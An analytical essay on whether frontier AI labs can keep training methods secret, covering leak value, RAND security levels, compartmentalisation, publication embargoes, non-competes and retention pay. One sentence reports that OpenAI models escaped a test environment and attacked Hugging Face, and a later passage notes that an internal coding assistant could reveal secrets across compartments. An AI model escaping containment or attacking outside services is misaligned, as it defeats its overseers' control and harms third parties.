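These figures assume that the follower wouldn't have found the method itself. If its own team was two months away from finding it, learning the secret saves at most two months. The benefit also disappears for later goals, because after those two months the company would have had the same method and chips either way. The benefit would last only if the company used the head start to discover something else.

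Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in computation for initial training. According to the table, knowing how to make that change would save a follower about ten months if *g* is 15. But DeepSeek matched o1 in 130 days, so even knowing the full method on the day o1 launched could have brought R1 forward by little more than four months.

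The formula reduces all progress to one number, but *GATE* (2025), a paper on modelling the economics of AI automation, notes that better methods may cut the cost of existing abilities faster than they make new ones possible. The yearly threefold gain from methods may already include the effects of some leaks.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives reasons to doubt that training efficiency improves exponentially at all, including that many optimisations suit one particular setup and soon reach a limit. If other methods contributed nothing and hardware still contributed a factor of 5 a year, learning a secret method that tripled efficiency would save a follower about eight months.

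### Do secrets matter more than chips?

Aschenbrenner argued in Situational Awareness that American labs' secrets could soon be worth 10 to 100 times as much computing power. For a follower with *g* at 15, that is roughly 10 to 20 months of progress. He expected labs to run short of useful training text and to need new methods, such as reinforcement learning, to keep improving. A rival without those methods would be stuck however many chips it had. He therefore thought leaked secrets were probably the most likely way for China to stay competitive.

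Amodei told a Council on Foreign Relations audience in March 2025 that some algorithmic secrets are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". The amount is plausible, since a method that tripled the efficiency of a $150 million training run would save $100 million. But he didn't say which secrets he meant, and he was asking for government help against espionage. He also argued that chips remain essential, because a company with more chips can build a better model with the same methods.

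Mertens and colleagues put more weight on chips, concluding that no company or country is likely to stay ahead at the frontier without better access to computing power. They still think know-how may spread more slowly than people often assume, because part of each company's efficiency is specific to that company. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that developers with small budgets eventually catch up. It accepts that secrecy could slow them down, but its conclusion holds as long as some progress in methods continues to spread.

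Much of this disagreement depends on what kind of method someone has in mind. A follower that lacks a method for tripling efficiency can use three times as many chips instead, if it can get them, but extra chips can't replace a method that achieves something the old approach couldn't at any scale. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was the sort of breakthrough Aschenbrenner expected, yet DeepSeek and Moonshot had working versions within months. This counts against his claim that rivals would be stuck, unless the two companies got the method from a leak, which DeepSeek's earlier work makes less likely.

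His forecast that American labs would be years ahead also depended on their keeping their secrets, so a small gap today could mean that the secrets leaked or that followers didn't need them. The o1 case supports the second explanation. A single leaked method probably saves a capable follower a few months, and would save years only if it were very valuable and the follower had little chance of finding it independently.

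### What the open-weight lag can tell us

Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer lags of 6–7 months in cyber skills and about seven months on a test of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 8–10 months on private benchmarks but only 4–6 on public ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models for tests they have seen.

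These lags remain after hiring, papers, distillation, independent research and new chips have all had their effect, so they don't show how much any one of these contributed. They are also the most time followers could save through perfect knowledge of the methods behind today's closed models, which is about four months on Epoch's overall index. Followers may be further behind what frontier labs know, because the labs also have unreleased models and methods.

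The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that recent open models had about the same cyber skills as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Senior researchers from OpenAI and Google had joined Chinese companies in the meantime, but the most visible hires don't explain the narrower gap. The best-known recruits went to ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, while the models the institute names came from Zhipu AI and DeepSeek. The recruits' knowledge could still have spread to those two companies, or less famous recruits could have brought similar knowledge.

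## Can a lab keep its methods secret and still recruit?

Even a few months' lead can be very valuable to a frontier lab, so it has good reason to limit what its researchers know and whom they may tell. But those limits can slow its research and put off the people it wants to hire.

In a July 2026 RAND report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how strict the limits would have to be to keep out different kinds of adversary. They leave each lab to decide which of its methods justify such limits.

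### Whom RAND consulted

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and the other ten sent written answers. The experts went through a long list of routes to a lab's methods and judged which adversaries could use each one and which defences would stop them. The researchers turned the experts' yes-or-no answers into scores from 1 to 5, then looked for places where the proposed defences seemed too weak or stronger than necessary. They also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

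The final list has 44 routes, in classes such as software flaws, compromised suppliers, entry to buildings and contact with people. The experts rated the routes that rely on contact with people as highly feasible for every adversary, from an amateur with $1,000 to a government spending up to $1 billion. They were especially worried about employees accidentally giving something away, which technical controls alone can't prevent.

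These scores record opinions about how feasible leaks are, not how often they actually happen. Nearly all the experts worked in security. The report lists only one specialist in AI research and one in AI safety, so the group probably knew far more about stopping leaks than about how the precautions would affect research. The report refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix is about compartmentalisation, so it is hard to tell how closely the experts agreed.

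### Why a method is harder to guard than a model

If a model has a trillion parameters and each takes up one byte, its weights take up a terabyte. A lab could keep them on a few servers and limit outgoing data to a megabyte a second. Copying them would then take more than 11 days, which gives the lab time to notice. A useful hint about a training method might take up only 100 bytes, so a speed limit wouldn't stop it, and someone could also memorize it.

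More people also need to know a lab's methods than need access to its model weights. Engineers can use a model without handling its weights, but they can't improve a training recipe without knowing what is in it. Protecting only the code leaves the recipe exposed in documents and in developers' memories.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalisation as the main remedy. It limits how much an engineer can take with her to a rival, though it can't stop her from moving or make her forget what she knows.

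### What each level asks of staff

The report defines five security levels, each of which adds to the one before.

| Level | The adversary it should stop | What staff have to accept | Effect on research, according to RAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with up to $1,000 | Ordinary rules on passwords and logins | Minimal |
| 2 | A skilled individual with up to $10,000 | Sharing sensitive work only with teams that need it, security training, a formal exit procedure | Minimal |
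| 3 | A criminal group with up to $1 million, or a disloyal employee | Background checks, monitoring of computer use, spot checks, a separate non-disclosure agreement for each compartment, no personal devices for research | Noticeable |
| 4 | A capable state agency with up to $10 million | Approval for foreign travel, disclosure of risky personal relationships, review of papers and social media, searches on leaving secure rooms, remote work only from approved offices | Likely to change how the whole organisation works |
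| 5 | A leading state's top-priority operation, with up to $1 billion | Security clearance, access to a single compartment, no remote work, no discussion of methods outside secure areas, possibly living on site | The same, with security put ahead of convenience even in an emergency |

Defence contractors already operate at roughly level 3. The step to level 4 matters most for recruitment, because the rules begin to cover employees' travel, relationships and public posts. Level 3 is meant to protect against disloyal employees, so a lab that mainly fears losing its methods to another company might reasonably stop there.

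Level 5 could also rule out many of the best candidates. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest restricting some methods to people cleared by a single country, with no routine sharing with foreign staff. Many researchers at American labs were born in China. Some may since have become American citizens, but a lab could still lose a large part of its research staff under such a rule.

The experts disagreed most about these higher levels. Both sides accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive, but they differed over whether a lab's methods were valuable enough to justify the disruption. The workshop didn't produce a measure of the methods' value or of the disruption.

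### A question from another team

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with a fictional Dr Chen, who helps choose a lab's training data. Another team has a recipe that saves a lot of computation, and she needs to know how well it works with different mixtures of data.

When a researcher asks for another team's recipe in a lab with no compartments, a colleague pastes all of it into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary. At level 3, someone on that team must write a version that reveals none of the recipe's techniques, and software logs the transfer. At level 4, two people must approve the transfer, and her copy carries a unique mark that would identify her if it leaked. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. An administrator passes on her request, and the answer reaches her on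 a storage device that must be handed over under a two-person rule.

Dr Chen always gets an answer, but only to the question she asked. If she had read the whole recipe, she might have noticed that one of its filters would remove the data she was about to buy. The laser laboratories Collins studied had the same problem, and strict compartments could create it between two teams in the same building.

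### What OpenAI did

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was using a system called "tenting" that let only approved team members see a project's information. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), the system separated code, data and even conversations, and covered projects including o1. OpenAI had also introduced fingerprint scans for sensitive areas and tightened its vetting of staff. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* adds that internal systems stayed offline unless someone explicitly approved a connection.

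These details came from unnamed people close to the company. OpenAI itself was much vaguer, saying it was "investing heavily in our security and privacy programs" and denying that it was responding to a particular breach, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*.

Some of the reported measures, such as the fingerprint scans and isolated networks, belong to RAND's level 4. That doesn't put OpenAI at level 4, because the levels are cumulative and the reports don't mention searches at the door or limits on travel.

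People told the Financial Times that tenting slowed development and made it harder for teams to work together. One said that at first "you either had everything or nothing", although OpenAI later got better at giving people access to only what they needed. This may have reduced the disruption, but nobody has published a measurement of how much work OpenAI lost.

The o1 case also shows a limit to what compartments can protect. DeepSeek already had its own training algorithm, so even perfect secrecy inside OpenAI might not have delayed R1 much. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI sped up its security changes after R1 appeared, amid allegations that DeepSeek had trained on ChatGPT's answers. Restricting employees' access to one another's projects would not prevent such training.

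OpenAI announced more security protocols in August 2026, after its models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). OpenAI was responding to its models' actions rather than to researchers leaving with its methods, but stricter isolation of its systems might help with both problems.

### What Google DeepMind did

Google DeepMind's best-known restriction applies to papers. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that the company had made its paper review stricter and more bureaucratic, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Nolan adds that some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI faced a six-month embargo.

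DeepMind said at the time that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research. That could be true even if it held back its most valuable papers, since a lab can publish hundreds of studies a year and withhold the few that rivals most want. The number of papers it publishes would therefore be a poor measure of its openness.

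A six-month embargo is fairly mild for the researcher, who eventually gets credit unless someone else publishes first, but it could still be useful to the lab. Such an embargo on o1's methods would have lasted until after DeepSeek released R1. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, the computation needed for a given result falls by a factor of 2^(6/8) ≈ 1.7 in six months, so most methods would still be worth reading about when the embargo ended.

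### What scientists will give up to publish

The best-known estimate of how much scientists value publishing comes from *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004), which studied job offers to postdoctoral biologists, who have finished a doctorate but don't yet have a permanent post. The working-paper version found that firms that let employees publish paid 25% less on average.

Comparing the salaries of scientists who publish with those of scientists who don't would be misleading, because the most able scientists can often get both high pay and freedom to publish. Stern avoided this problem by comparing different job offers made to the same person.

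| Scientist | Offer without publishing | Offer with publishing | Offer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $120,000 | $90,000 | With publishing |
| Ben | $80,000 | $60,000 | Without publishing |

The offers Ana and Ben rejected show that each would earn a quarter less in a job that let them publish. The jobs they accepted suggest the opposite, since Ana, who publishes, makes $90,000 and Ben, who doesn't, makes $80,000. Stern's result depends heavily on comparing offers made to the same scientist, but it held when he left out academic jobs. The summary of the *Management Science* version of *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* reports the same negative relationship between publishing and pay but gives no percentage.

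Stern recognised that firms may also benefit from openness. A company whose scientists publish and attend conferences may hear about discoveries sooner, and might share the resulting profits with its staff through higher pay. Any such increase would shrink the measured pay discount, so the 25% figure may understate how much scientists value openness.

The biologists may not have known exactly what they were getting, though. *Scientific workforce* (Williams, 2015) summarises the economist Paula Stephan's argument that scientists often choose careers with little information, partly because they love the subject. A firm can also promise a candidate that she may publish, then reject her papers later. DeepMind changed its publication rules after many of its researchers had joined.

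Sauermann and Roach describe the result as a trade-off between publishing and pay, and suggest that academics may increasingly face it too. If the trade-off were the same in AI, a lab that banned publishing would have to pay $400,000 to someone who would accept $300,000 from a lab that allowed it. For 1,000 researchers, the extra cost would be $100 million a year. Amodei valued a single algorithmic secret at $100 million, so a frontier lab might consider the extra pay worthwhile.

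### Why Apple began to publish

Apple was known for keeping its AI research secret, and people in the field thought this made it harder for the company to hire. In December 2016, Ruslan Salakhutdinov, Apple's new director of AI research, told a meeting at the conference now called NeurIPS that Apple's researchers could publish. Apple released a paper on training with artificial images later that month and started an online machine-learning journal the following year.

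The decision suggests that even a very secretive company thought publishing was worth some loss of control, although Apple could publish general research and still keep product details secret. The decision doesn't show how much the new policy helped recruitment, because Apple was also putting more money into AI and had just hired a well-known professor to lead the work.

Apple let its researchers publish, but Ruoming Pang, who led the team that built its foundation models, still left for a better offer from Meta in July 2025.

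### Did publication limits drive people out of DeepMind?

Tom Hurd, who founded Zeki Data, told Nolan that DeepMind began to lose ground in recruitment as it tightened its publication rules. Zeki thinks the rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions for people who care about research. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of the research and engineering hires that Zeki's companies made across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 its share was only 18.6%.

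Zeki's comparison of DeepMind's hires with its departures starts in 2023, about two years before the reports of the embargo, so the dates fit only loosely. The published figures don't show how much of the decline had already happened by the time of those reports. Competition also grew, and a lab can keep hiring at the same rate but lose market share because Anthropic and Mistral are hiring faster.

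Three current and two former employees gave Nolan other reasons for the departures: cash-heavy offers from rivals, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, poor morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. A former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, but "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google." This complaint is about losing control of one's research, and a researcher could make it even if Google approved every paper.

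Google had other troubles too. In Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026), employees described tension over delayed models and a public dispute about defence contracts. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines in recent months.

Most of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the previous year joined Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Those companies publish little about how they train their best models, so few of these people can have moved mainly for the freedom to publish such methods. Some of the others may have left for that reason. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 with three colleagues to start a company called Discovery Loop, and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence. Founders can set their own publication rules, but they may also be drawn by the chance to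 choose their research and own much of the company.

The publication limits probably contributed to a wider feeling that DeepMind had stopped being a research lab. I would need better evidence to conclude that they mattered more than pay or the shift towards products, and where the departing researchers went is evidence against that.

### Does freedom to publish still matter?

Stern's biologists could choose between firms that allowed publishing and firms that didn't. An AI researcher who wants to train the largest models has less choice, because the companies with enough chips nearly all restrict what their staff may reveal. If every frontier lab is secretive, none is at much of a disadvantage when hiring from the others. The disadvantage may be large for the first lab to restrict publishing but almost disappear by the time the last one does.

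Hiring figures show that a lab can withhold its main methods and still recruit very quickly. OpenAI's research and engineering staff grew by about 97% a year from 2022, according to Nolan, and Anthropic's grew even faster. These figures don't show that researchers are indifferent to publishing, because both labs started out much smaller and could offer shares that might multiply in value.

Publishing probably matters more to people at the start of their careers. Rivals already know what Noam Shazeer can do, but a recent graduate who spends three years on unpublished work has little to show her next employer and has to rely on former colleagues to recommend her. That may make a secretive lab less attractive to her, or it may benefit the lab by making it harder for her to leave.

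### How much does secrecy slow a lab's own work?

Suppose strict rules prevent one leak a year that would have saved followers two months. If the rules also slow the lab's progress by 20%, the lab loses 2.4 months of progress a year, which is more than followers would have gained from the leak. The rules help the lab keep its lead only if they slow its progress by less than 2/12, or about 17%.

If the rules cover only a tenth of the researchers and slow them by 20%, the lab as a whole loses about a quarter of a month, assuming everyone's work contributes equally. These researchers probably contribute more than their share, but narrow secrecy would still delay the lab much less than applying the same rules to everyone.

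This is the best argument for guarding a few methods closely without restricting the rest of the lab. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that a lab can rely on this approach, because some of the most important ideas are small and easy to pass on. The lab would also have to recognise a valuable method early, which is hard if the method looks unimpressive in small tests. By the time a lab knows it needs to protect such a method, many of its staff may have heard about it.

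Still, narrow secrecy can be worthwhile even if the lab doesn't identify every valuable idea. The lab could share early experiments freely and restrict access once it chooses a method for its next large training run. At that point, fewer people know the exact settings or have seen the evidence that the method works at scale, and those details are much harder to pass on in casual conversation than the general idea.

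### What happens to safety research?

Secrecy can hurt outsiders more than it hurts the lab. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* cites a Financial Times account of DeepMind's rules, in which researchers said the company had held back work that made Google's models look weak and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Other developers can learn from such studies which faults to look for in their own models, but would learn little about how to train better ones.

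A lab could in principle keep its training methods secret and still publish its safety research, but the two are sometimes hard to separate. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on AI safety, described RLHF in a joint paper. RLHF later became one of the most commercially valuable training methods in the field. If anyone had foreseen this, a reviewer told to stop anything that might help a competitor would have had good reason to stop the paper.

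Most safety findings are easier to classify. Researchers can report that a model misleads its users without disclosing its data mixture, and a lab can privately warn other developers about a fault before publishing. Brief delays for review would do little harm in either case. A rule against publishing results that embarrass the company does more damage, because it blocks the results outsiders most need and protects very little know-how.

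Compartments can also hide safety problems from a lab's own staff. An engineer who sees only the reward system may not know that another team is about to connect the model to the internet. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include protection for whistleblowers from level 2 upwards, but that helps only if someone can see enough of a project to notice a problem.

### AI agents inside the compartments

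If AI agents can run a lab's experiments, the lab might need only a handful of people who understand a new training recipe, where it once needed dozens. The recipe would then be easier to keep secret, because fewer employees could take it to a rival.

The agent would still need access, though. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant that can read most of a lab's code might reveal one team's work to someone on another team who isn't allowed to see it. Dr Chen might ask the assistant why her data performs badly and get the secret recipe in the answer. A model trained on the lab's internal documents could reveal it too.

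The report therefore recommends controlling the use of secret methods as training data from level 2, and banning outside companies' cloud-based coding assistants for sensitive work at level 4. A lab could instead give each compartment its own agent, but that agent would have no more information about other teams' work than the people it assists.

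## Can people be kept from leaving, and at what cost?

Compartmentalizing research limits what an engineer knows when she leaves a lab, but it doesn't stop her from leaving. To keep her, the lab can restrict her by contract or pay her enough to stay, and a government can make it harder for her to go abroad.

Contracts can restrict a departing researcher in two ways. A non-compete clause bars her from joining a rival for a set time after her job ends. On garden leave, she is still an employee, and the lab pays her not to work until her notice period ends. People waiting out a non-compete in Britain, however, usually earn nothing, according to The Irish Times' *The career costs of non-competes* (2026).

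### Where non-competes hold

Non-competes have been void in California since 1872, with a few exceptions such as the sale of a business. The current ban is section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code, and two laws strengthened it from January 2024. Mondaq reports that employees can now sue over non-competes, that the ban covers agreements signed in other states, and that employers have to tell staff their existing non-competes are void. Some employers still put non-competes in contracts, perhaps because an employee who doesn't know the law may obey anyway.

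OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California, where noncompete agreements are generally unenforceable, so a researcher there can leave one and immediately start at another. If her old lab wants to stop her, it usually has to sue over trade secrets.

Other states differ widely. Florida now allows non-competes of up to four years, after lobbying by the hedge fund Citadel. In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried to ban nearly all non-competes nationwide, but a Texas judge struck down the rule in August. The FTC abandoned its appeal in September 2025. That same month the agency opened a public inquiry into the clauses, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025).

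British courts enforce a non-compete clause only if the employer can convince them that it is reasonable. The law sets no maximum length, no minimum salary and no duty to pay the employee while the clause applies, according to Mondaq's *Government Announces Plans To Limit Non-competes In New Legislation*. The Department for Business and Trade thinks courts would accept more than 12 months only in exceptional cases. About 5 million employees have a non-compete, typically for six months, and the clauses are most common among people earning £100,000 or more.

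A non-compete clause can deter people from leaving even if a court would reject it. Few employees are likely to challenge one in court, since the loser generally pays the winner's legal costs. Damien Couture, a quantitative trader, left Jump Trading for a rival in 2023. He had already served 12 months' notice, but Jump sued to hold him to a non-compete of up to another year. He spent almost £1 million on lawyers before reaching a settlement that let him stay in his new job.

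### A year off from DeepMind

In spring 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind used non-competes to stop some of its British staff from joining rivals. The non-competes lasted about six months for some people working on Gemini and a year, on paid leave, for some senior researchers. According to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*, one former employee asked who would sign someone who couldn't start for a year, and said "That's forever in AI". Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that DeepMind staff were contacting him in despair to ask how to escape. Google said it used non-competes selectively and that its contracts were in line with the market.

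De Freitas worked for a company that was recruiting from DeepMind, so he had an interest in making the terms look bad. The reports also rely on former employees and give no figure for how many people have such a clause. Terms evidently vary, since Edward Hughes had only three months' garden leave when he left DeepMind to co-found the start-up Inherent.

These terms haven't stopped people from leaving. More might have left without them, but the departure figures Nolan reported combine all of DeepMind's offices, including those in California, so they can't be used to check this.

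The Californian offices also weaken the British clauses, because a rival in a hurry can recruit someone from California instead. Suppose ten people know a method, five in London and five in California, and each has a 10% chance of leaving for a rival in a given year. If all ten can start work immediately, the chance that at least one takes the method to a rival that year is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. If the five in London have to wait a year, the chance is still 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%.

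### How much is a delay worth?

A six-month wait before joining a rival would have been long enough to protect the secret of how OpenAI built o1. If an OpenAI researcher who knew everything about o1 had resigned on the day it launched, she could have started at a rival on 12 March 2025, seven weeks after DeepSeek published its method for R1.

Most secrets have no such clear expiry date, but each can be given a half-life *h*, the number of months in which a follower has an even chance of getting the method without the recruit. If the follower's chance of getting it stays the same each month, the probability that the follower still needs the recruit after *d* months is 2^(−*d*/*h*).

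| Half-life of the secret | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 6 months | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| 12 months | 84% | 71% | 50% |
| 24 months | 92% | 84% | 71% |

Nobody has measured how long unpublished AI methods stay secret. The time is probably short for an idea that many labs are already looking for, such as a way to train reasoning models. It is probably longer for details that a lab has little reason to publish and outsiders can't see, such as how it keeps a huge training run stable.

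The recipe also goes out of date. At the rate of progress that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, a year-old recipe needs about 2.8 times as much computation as a current one, and a recruit who has spent a year at home can describe only the old one.

Practised judgement should stay useful much longer than recipes and ideas. An engineer who can tell a failing chip from a bad batch of data will still be able to a year later, though she may have to learn new software. Couture thinks non-competes of up to a year are fine, because what people remember after that is skill and experience, which he considers too imprecise to count as confidential. That suggests a one-year delay protects recipes and ideas but only postpones a rival's use of the engineer's judgement.

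Garden leave stops a researcher from working, but she can still talk to people socially, and the ideas that lose their value fastest are also the easiest to pass on in conversation. She would still owe her employer confidentiality, but the employer would find this hard to enforce.

Paid leave for a departing researcher costs a rich lab relatively little. Six months' leave for someone on $1 million a year costs $500,000, and Amodei has put the value of some single secrets at $100 million. The leave harms the researcher more, at least in a fast-moving field, because she falls behind her peers and rivals may not want to wait for her. It also makes hiring harder for her new employer. Jacomo Corbo, who founded the start-up PhysicsX, told the Financial Times that he was negotiating over one recruit's 15-month non-compete, and that such restrictions had made him consider hiring more in the United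 States.

### What happened in Michigan and Hawaii

The best evidence on whether non-competes reduce movement comes from places that changed their laws on them. Michigan had banned the clauses since 1905, but in 1985 its legislators passed an antitrust law that repealed the ban, apparently by accident. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming treated the repeal as a natural experiment in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009). If the legislators didn't mean to change the rule, they can't have changed it because engineers were leaving.

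Marx and colleagues used patents to track when inventors changed employers. They compared inventors in Michigan, which began enforcing non-competes in 1985, with those in states that didn't enforce them before or after that year, and allowed for changes in the car industry. Moves between employers fell by 8.1% in Michigan relative to those states, so about 92 of every 100 inventors who would otherwise have moved still did.

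The researchers couldn't see who had signed a non-compete, so the 8.1% is an average over people with and without one. The effect was presumably larger for those who had signed. It was also larger for inventors who specialised in a narrow technical field, as someone who has spent years on reinforcement learning for language models has.

Non-competes can push people out of their field. In *The Firm Strikes Back*, Marx (2011) interviewed 52 patent holders in one industry and surveyed 1,029 engineers in many others, and found that those with non-competes were more likely to take a job outside their speciality to avoid a possible lawsuit. Society then loses some of their skill, and the old employer gains only by keeping it from rivals.

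Hawaii did the opposite of Michigan and banned non-competes for technology workers in 2015. Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues estimated in *Locked In?* (2022) that the ban raised these workers' mobility by 11% and the pay of new hires by 4%. Hawaii has no frontier labs and few employers for workers who want to stay on the islands, so the effect may be a different size in London. But its direction was the opposite of Michigan's, as we would expect if the law affects how often people move.

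Balasubramanian and colleagues also studied job records from 30 states. Where courts enforced non-competes more readily, technology workers stayed longer in each job but were more likely to leave the state. A British non-compete could similarly push researchers towards employers in California, where Corbo was already thinking of hiring.

Both legal changes altered the movement of workers by roughly a tenth. If AI is similar, most know-how would still spread between labs under non-competes, though some of it would spread later.

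The evidence on innovation is more mixed. The Department for Business and Trade cites an FTC estimate that a national ban would have raised patenting by 20–34% a year. But companies that can't stop their engineers from joining rivals have more reason to patent inventions instead of keeping them secret, so some of the extra patents could be for inventions that would otherwise have stayed secret. The FTC also thought research spending might fall by as much as 8% or not change. Labs have more reason to teach staff they expect to stay. According to a 2019 study the department cites, firms do 14% more skills training where courts enforce non-competes to an average degree than where courts don't enforce them.

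### Did free movement build Silicon Valley?

In *Regional Advantage* (1994), Saxenian compared Silicon Valley with Route 128, the belt of technology companies around Boston. Both were leading centres of electronics in the 1970s, but Silicon Valley pulled ahead in the 1980s. She credited its culture, in which engineers changed jobs often and talked to people at other firms, whereas Boston's large companies tried to do everything themselves and valued loyalty.

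Gilson (1999), in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, thought California's job-changing culture arose because its courts, unlike those in Massachusetts, didn't enforce non-compete clauses. When engineers can move freely, each firm loses some know-how to its neighbours but gains some of theirs, and the region as a whole may do better. No firm would give up its own clauses while its rivals kept theirs, so it helped that California had banned them for everyone long before it had an electronics industry.

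In September 2026, 22 British founders and executives, many from AI start-ups, made the same argument in an open letter that called labour mobility "a classic collective action problem" (Koopman, 2026, *End the non-competes! Tech bosses warn 'unfair' rules are choking UK growth*).

Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006) found some support for Gilson in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*. Computer industry staff changed employers more often in Silicon Valley than in computer clusters outside California. Movement was also high in California's other computer clusters, which suggests that the state's ban on non-compete agreements matters, since those clusters share the ban but not Silicon Valley's particular culture. However, they found no such difference in other Californian industries, which the ban also covered. The ban may allow frequent movement without being enough to cause it.

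The difference between the two regions could also have many other explanations. Boston's firms had invested heavily in minicomputers, which lost out to personal computers, and Silicon Valley had Stanford and more venture capital. China's experience suggests that an industry may not need California's ban on non-competes. Chinese employers may impose non-competes of up to two years on technical staff if they pay them, yet several Chinese companies have come within months of the frontier. Even with non-competes allowed, about 30 specialists moved from ByteDance to Tencent in a year.

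Even if Gilson is right that employees moving between companies helped Silicon Valley grow, a rule that is good for a region may be bad for the lab that made the discovery. Frontier labs now want to limit that movement.

### What Britain might change

British governments considered reforming non-competes in 2016, 2020 and 2023 but passed no law, according to Mondaq's *Government Announces Reform To Non-competes In Employment Contracts* (2026). On 9 October 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation so that the clauses would no longer stop start-ups from hiring. In the Budget later that month, the government confirmed that the reform would apply to the whole economy but didn't specify whether it would be a ban, a time limit or a salary threshold, according to A&O Shearman's *Budget 2026* (2026). The government will first consult on other restrictive practices and then set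 out its position in early 2027, according to Withers' *UK Autumn 2026 Budget* (2026).

Most DeepMind researchers earn too much to benefit from a ban on non-competes below a salary threshold. A three-month limit, which the previous government proposed, would cut a year's delay by three-quarters. If a secret has a six-month half-life, the chance that a rival still needs the recruit to learn it when she starts would be 71% after three months, compared with 25% after a year.

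Burnham also complained that people are "held back and unpaid". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *PM Announces Plans To Restrict The Use Of Non-competes* (2026) suggests he may be considering making employers pay people during the restriction, as in France, Germany and Italy. That would shift part of the cost from workers to employers, but would change little for researchers whom DeepMind already pays while they wait.

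A full ban might also achieve less than it seems to. Some employers responded to the 2023 proposal by lengthening notice periods, which let them use garden leave instead. The founders' letter asks ministers to curb both. The Department for Business and Trade expects that employers might also share less information internally or withhold deferred pay from people who join a competitor. If DeepMind replaced its non-competes with stricter limits on internal sharing, its researchers could leave more easily but would find it harder to work together.

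Most of the people arguing about non-compete reform have an obvious interest in the outcome. The founders want to hire from larger companies. *The Government Renews Its Pledge To Restrict Non-compete Clauses* (2026) reports that when the law firm Mishcon de Reya surveyed its clients, employers most often preferred no change, and those who would accept a limit wanted six or 12 months. Start-ups could also lose from reform once they have secrets of their own, because a lab such as Google can outbid them for their best people.

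### Paying people to stay

In California, labs keep people mainly through pay. A lab usually grants shares that vest, so the employee receives them in instalments and loses the rest if she leaves. In 2025 the New York Times reported that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years, with up to $100 million in the first. On those terms, someone who left after a year would give up roughly $150 million or more. A rival could still hire him, but it would have to replace most of that money or offer something he valued more.

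Employees have less reason to stay as their shares vest, and a lab that makes leaving expensive can also put off recruits. In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had stopped making new employees wait six months for their first shares. This made joining OpenAI less risky, but it also meant that a disappointed recruit could leave after two months with some shares.

High pay often failed to keep prominent people. Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI about two years after Google made an expensive deal to bring him back. In July 2026 Axios reported that Lilian Weng had become the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines Lab within a year. The chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had left for Meta.

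These cases can't show how well retention pay works in general, because people who take a bonus and stay rarely make the news. A lab could measure this by comparing how often similar researchers leave when given different retention grants, but no lab has published such a comparison.

Some people leave for reasons that have little to do with pay. Axios lists access to computing power, influence over what the lab builds and freedom to pursue a preferred technical approach. Weng said that being a co-founder was affecting her health. Some researchers also fear that AI will soon automate much of their work, so they want to sell their expertise while it is still scarce. A four-year vesting schedule is less attractive to them because their skills may be worth less by the time it ends.

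When pay keeps researchers from leaving, it protects every kind of know-how, including their judgement, which garden leave does little to protect. The lab's shareholders bear most of the direct cost. Universities and smaller labs also bear some of it, because they have to compete with the same offers.

### China's travel approvals

The Chinese government has restricted AI staff's travel in ways no lab could. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that officials were requiring some AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad (The Straits Times, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*). Some engineers had previously only had to report their travel plans. Officials chose people, including founders, researchers and executives, for their importance to the country and not just their seniority. In September Bloomberg reported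 that the spouses and children of some key people also needed approval, even for short trips (The Business Times, *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, 2026).

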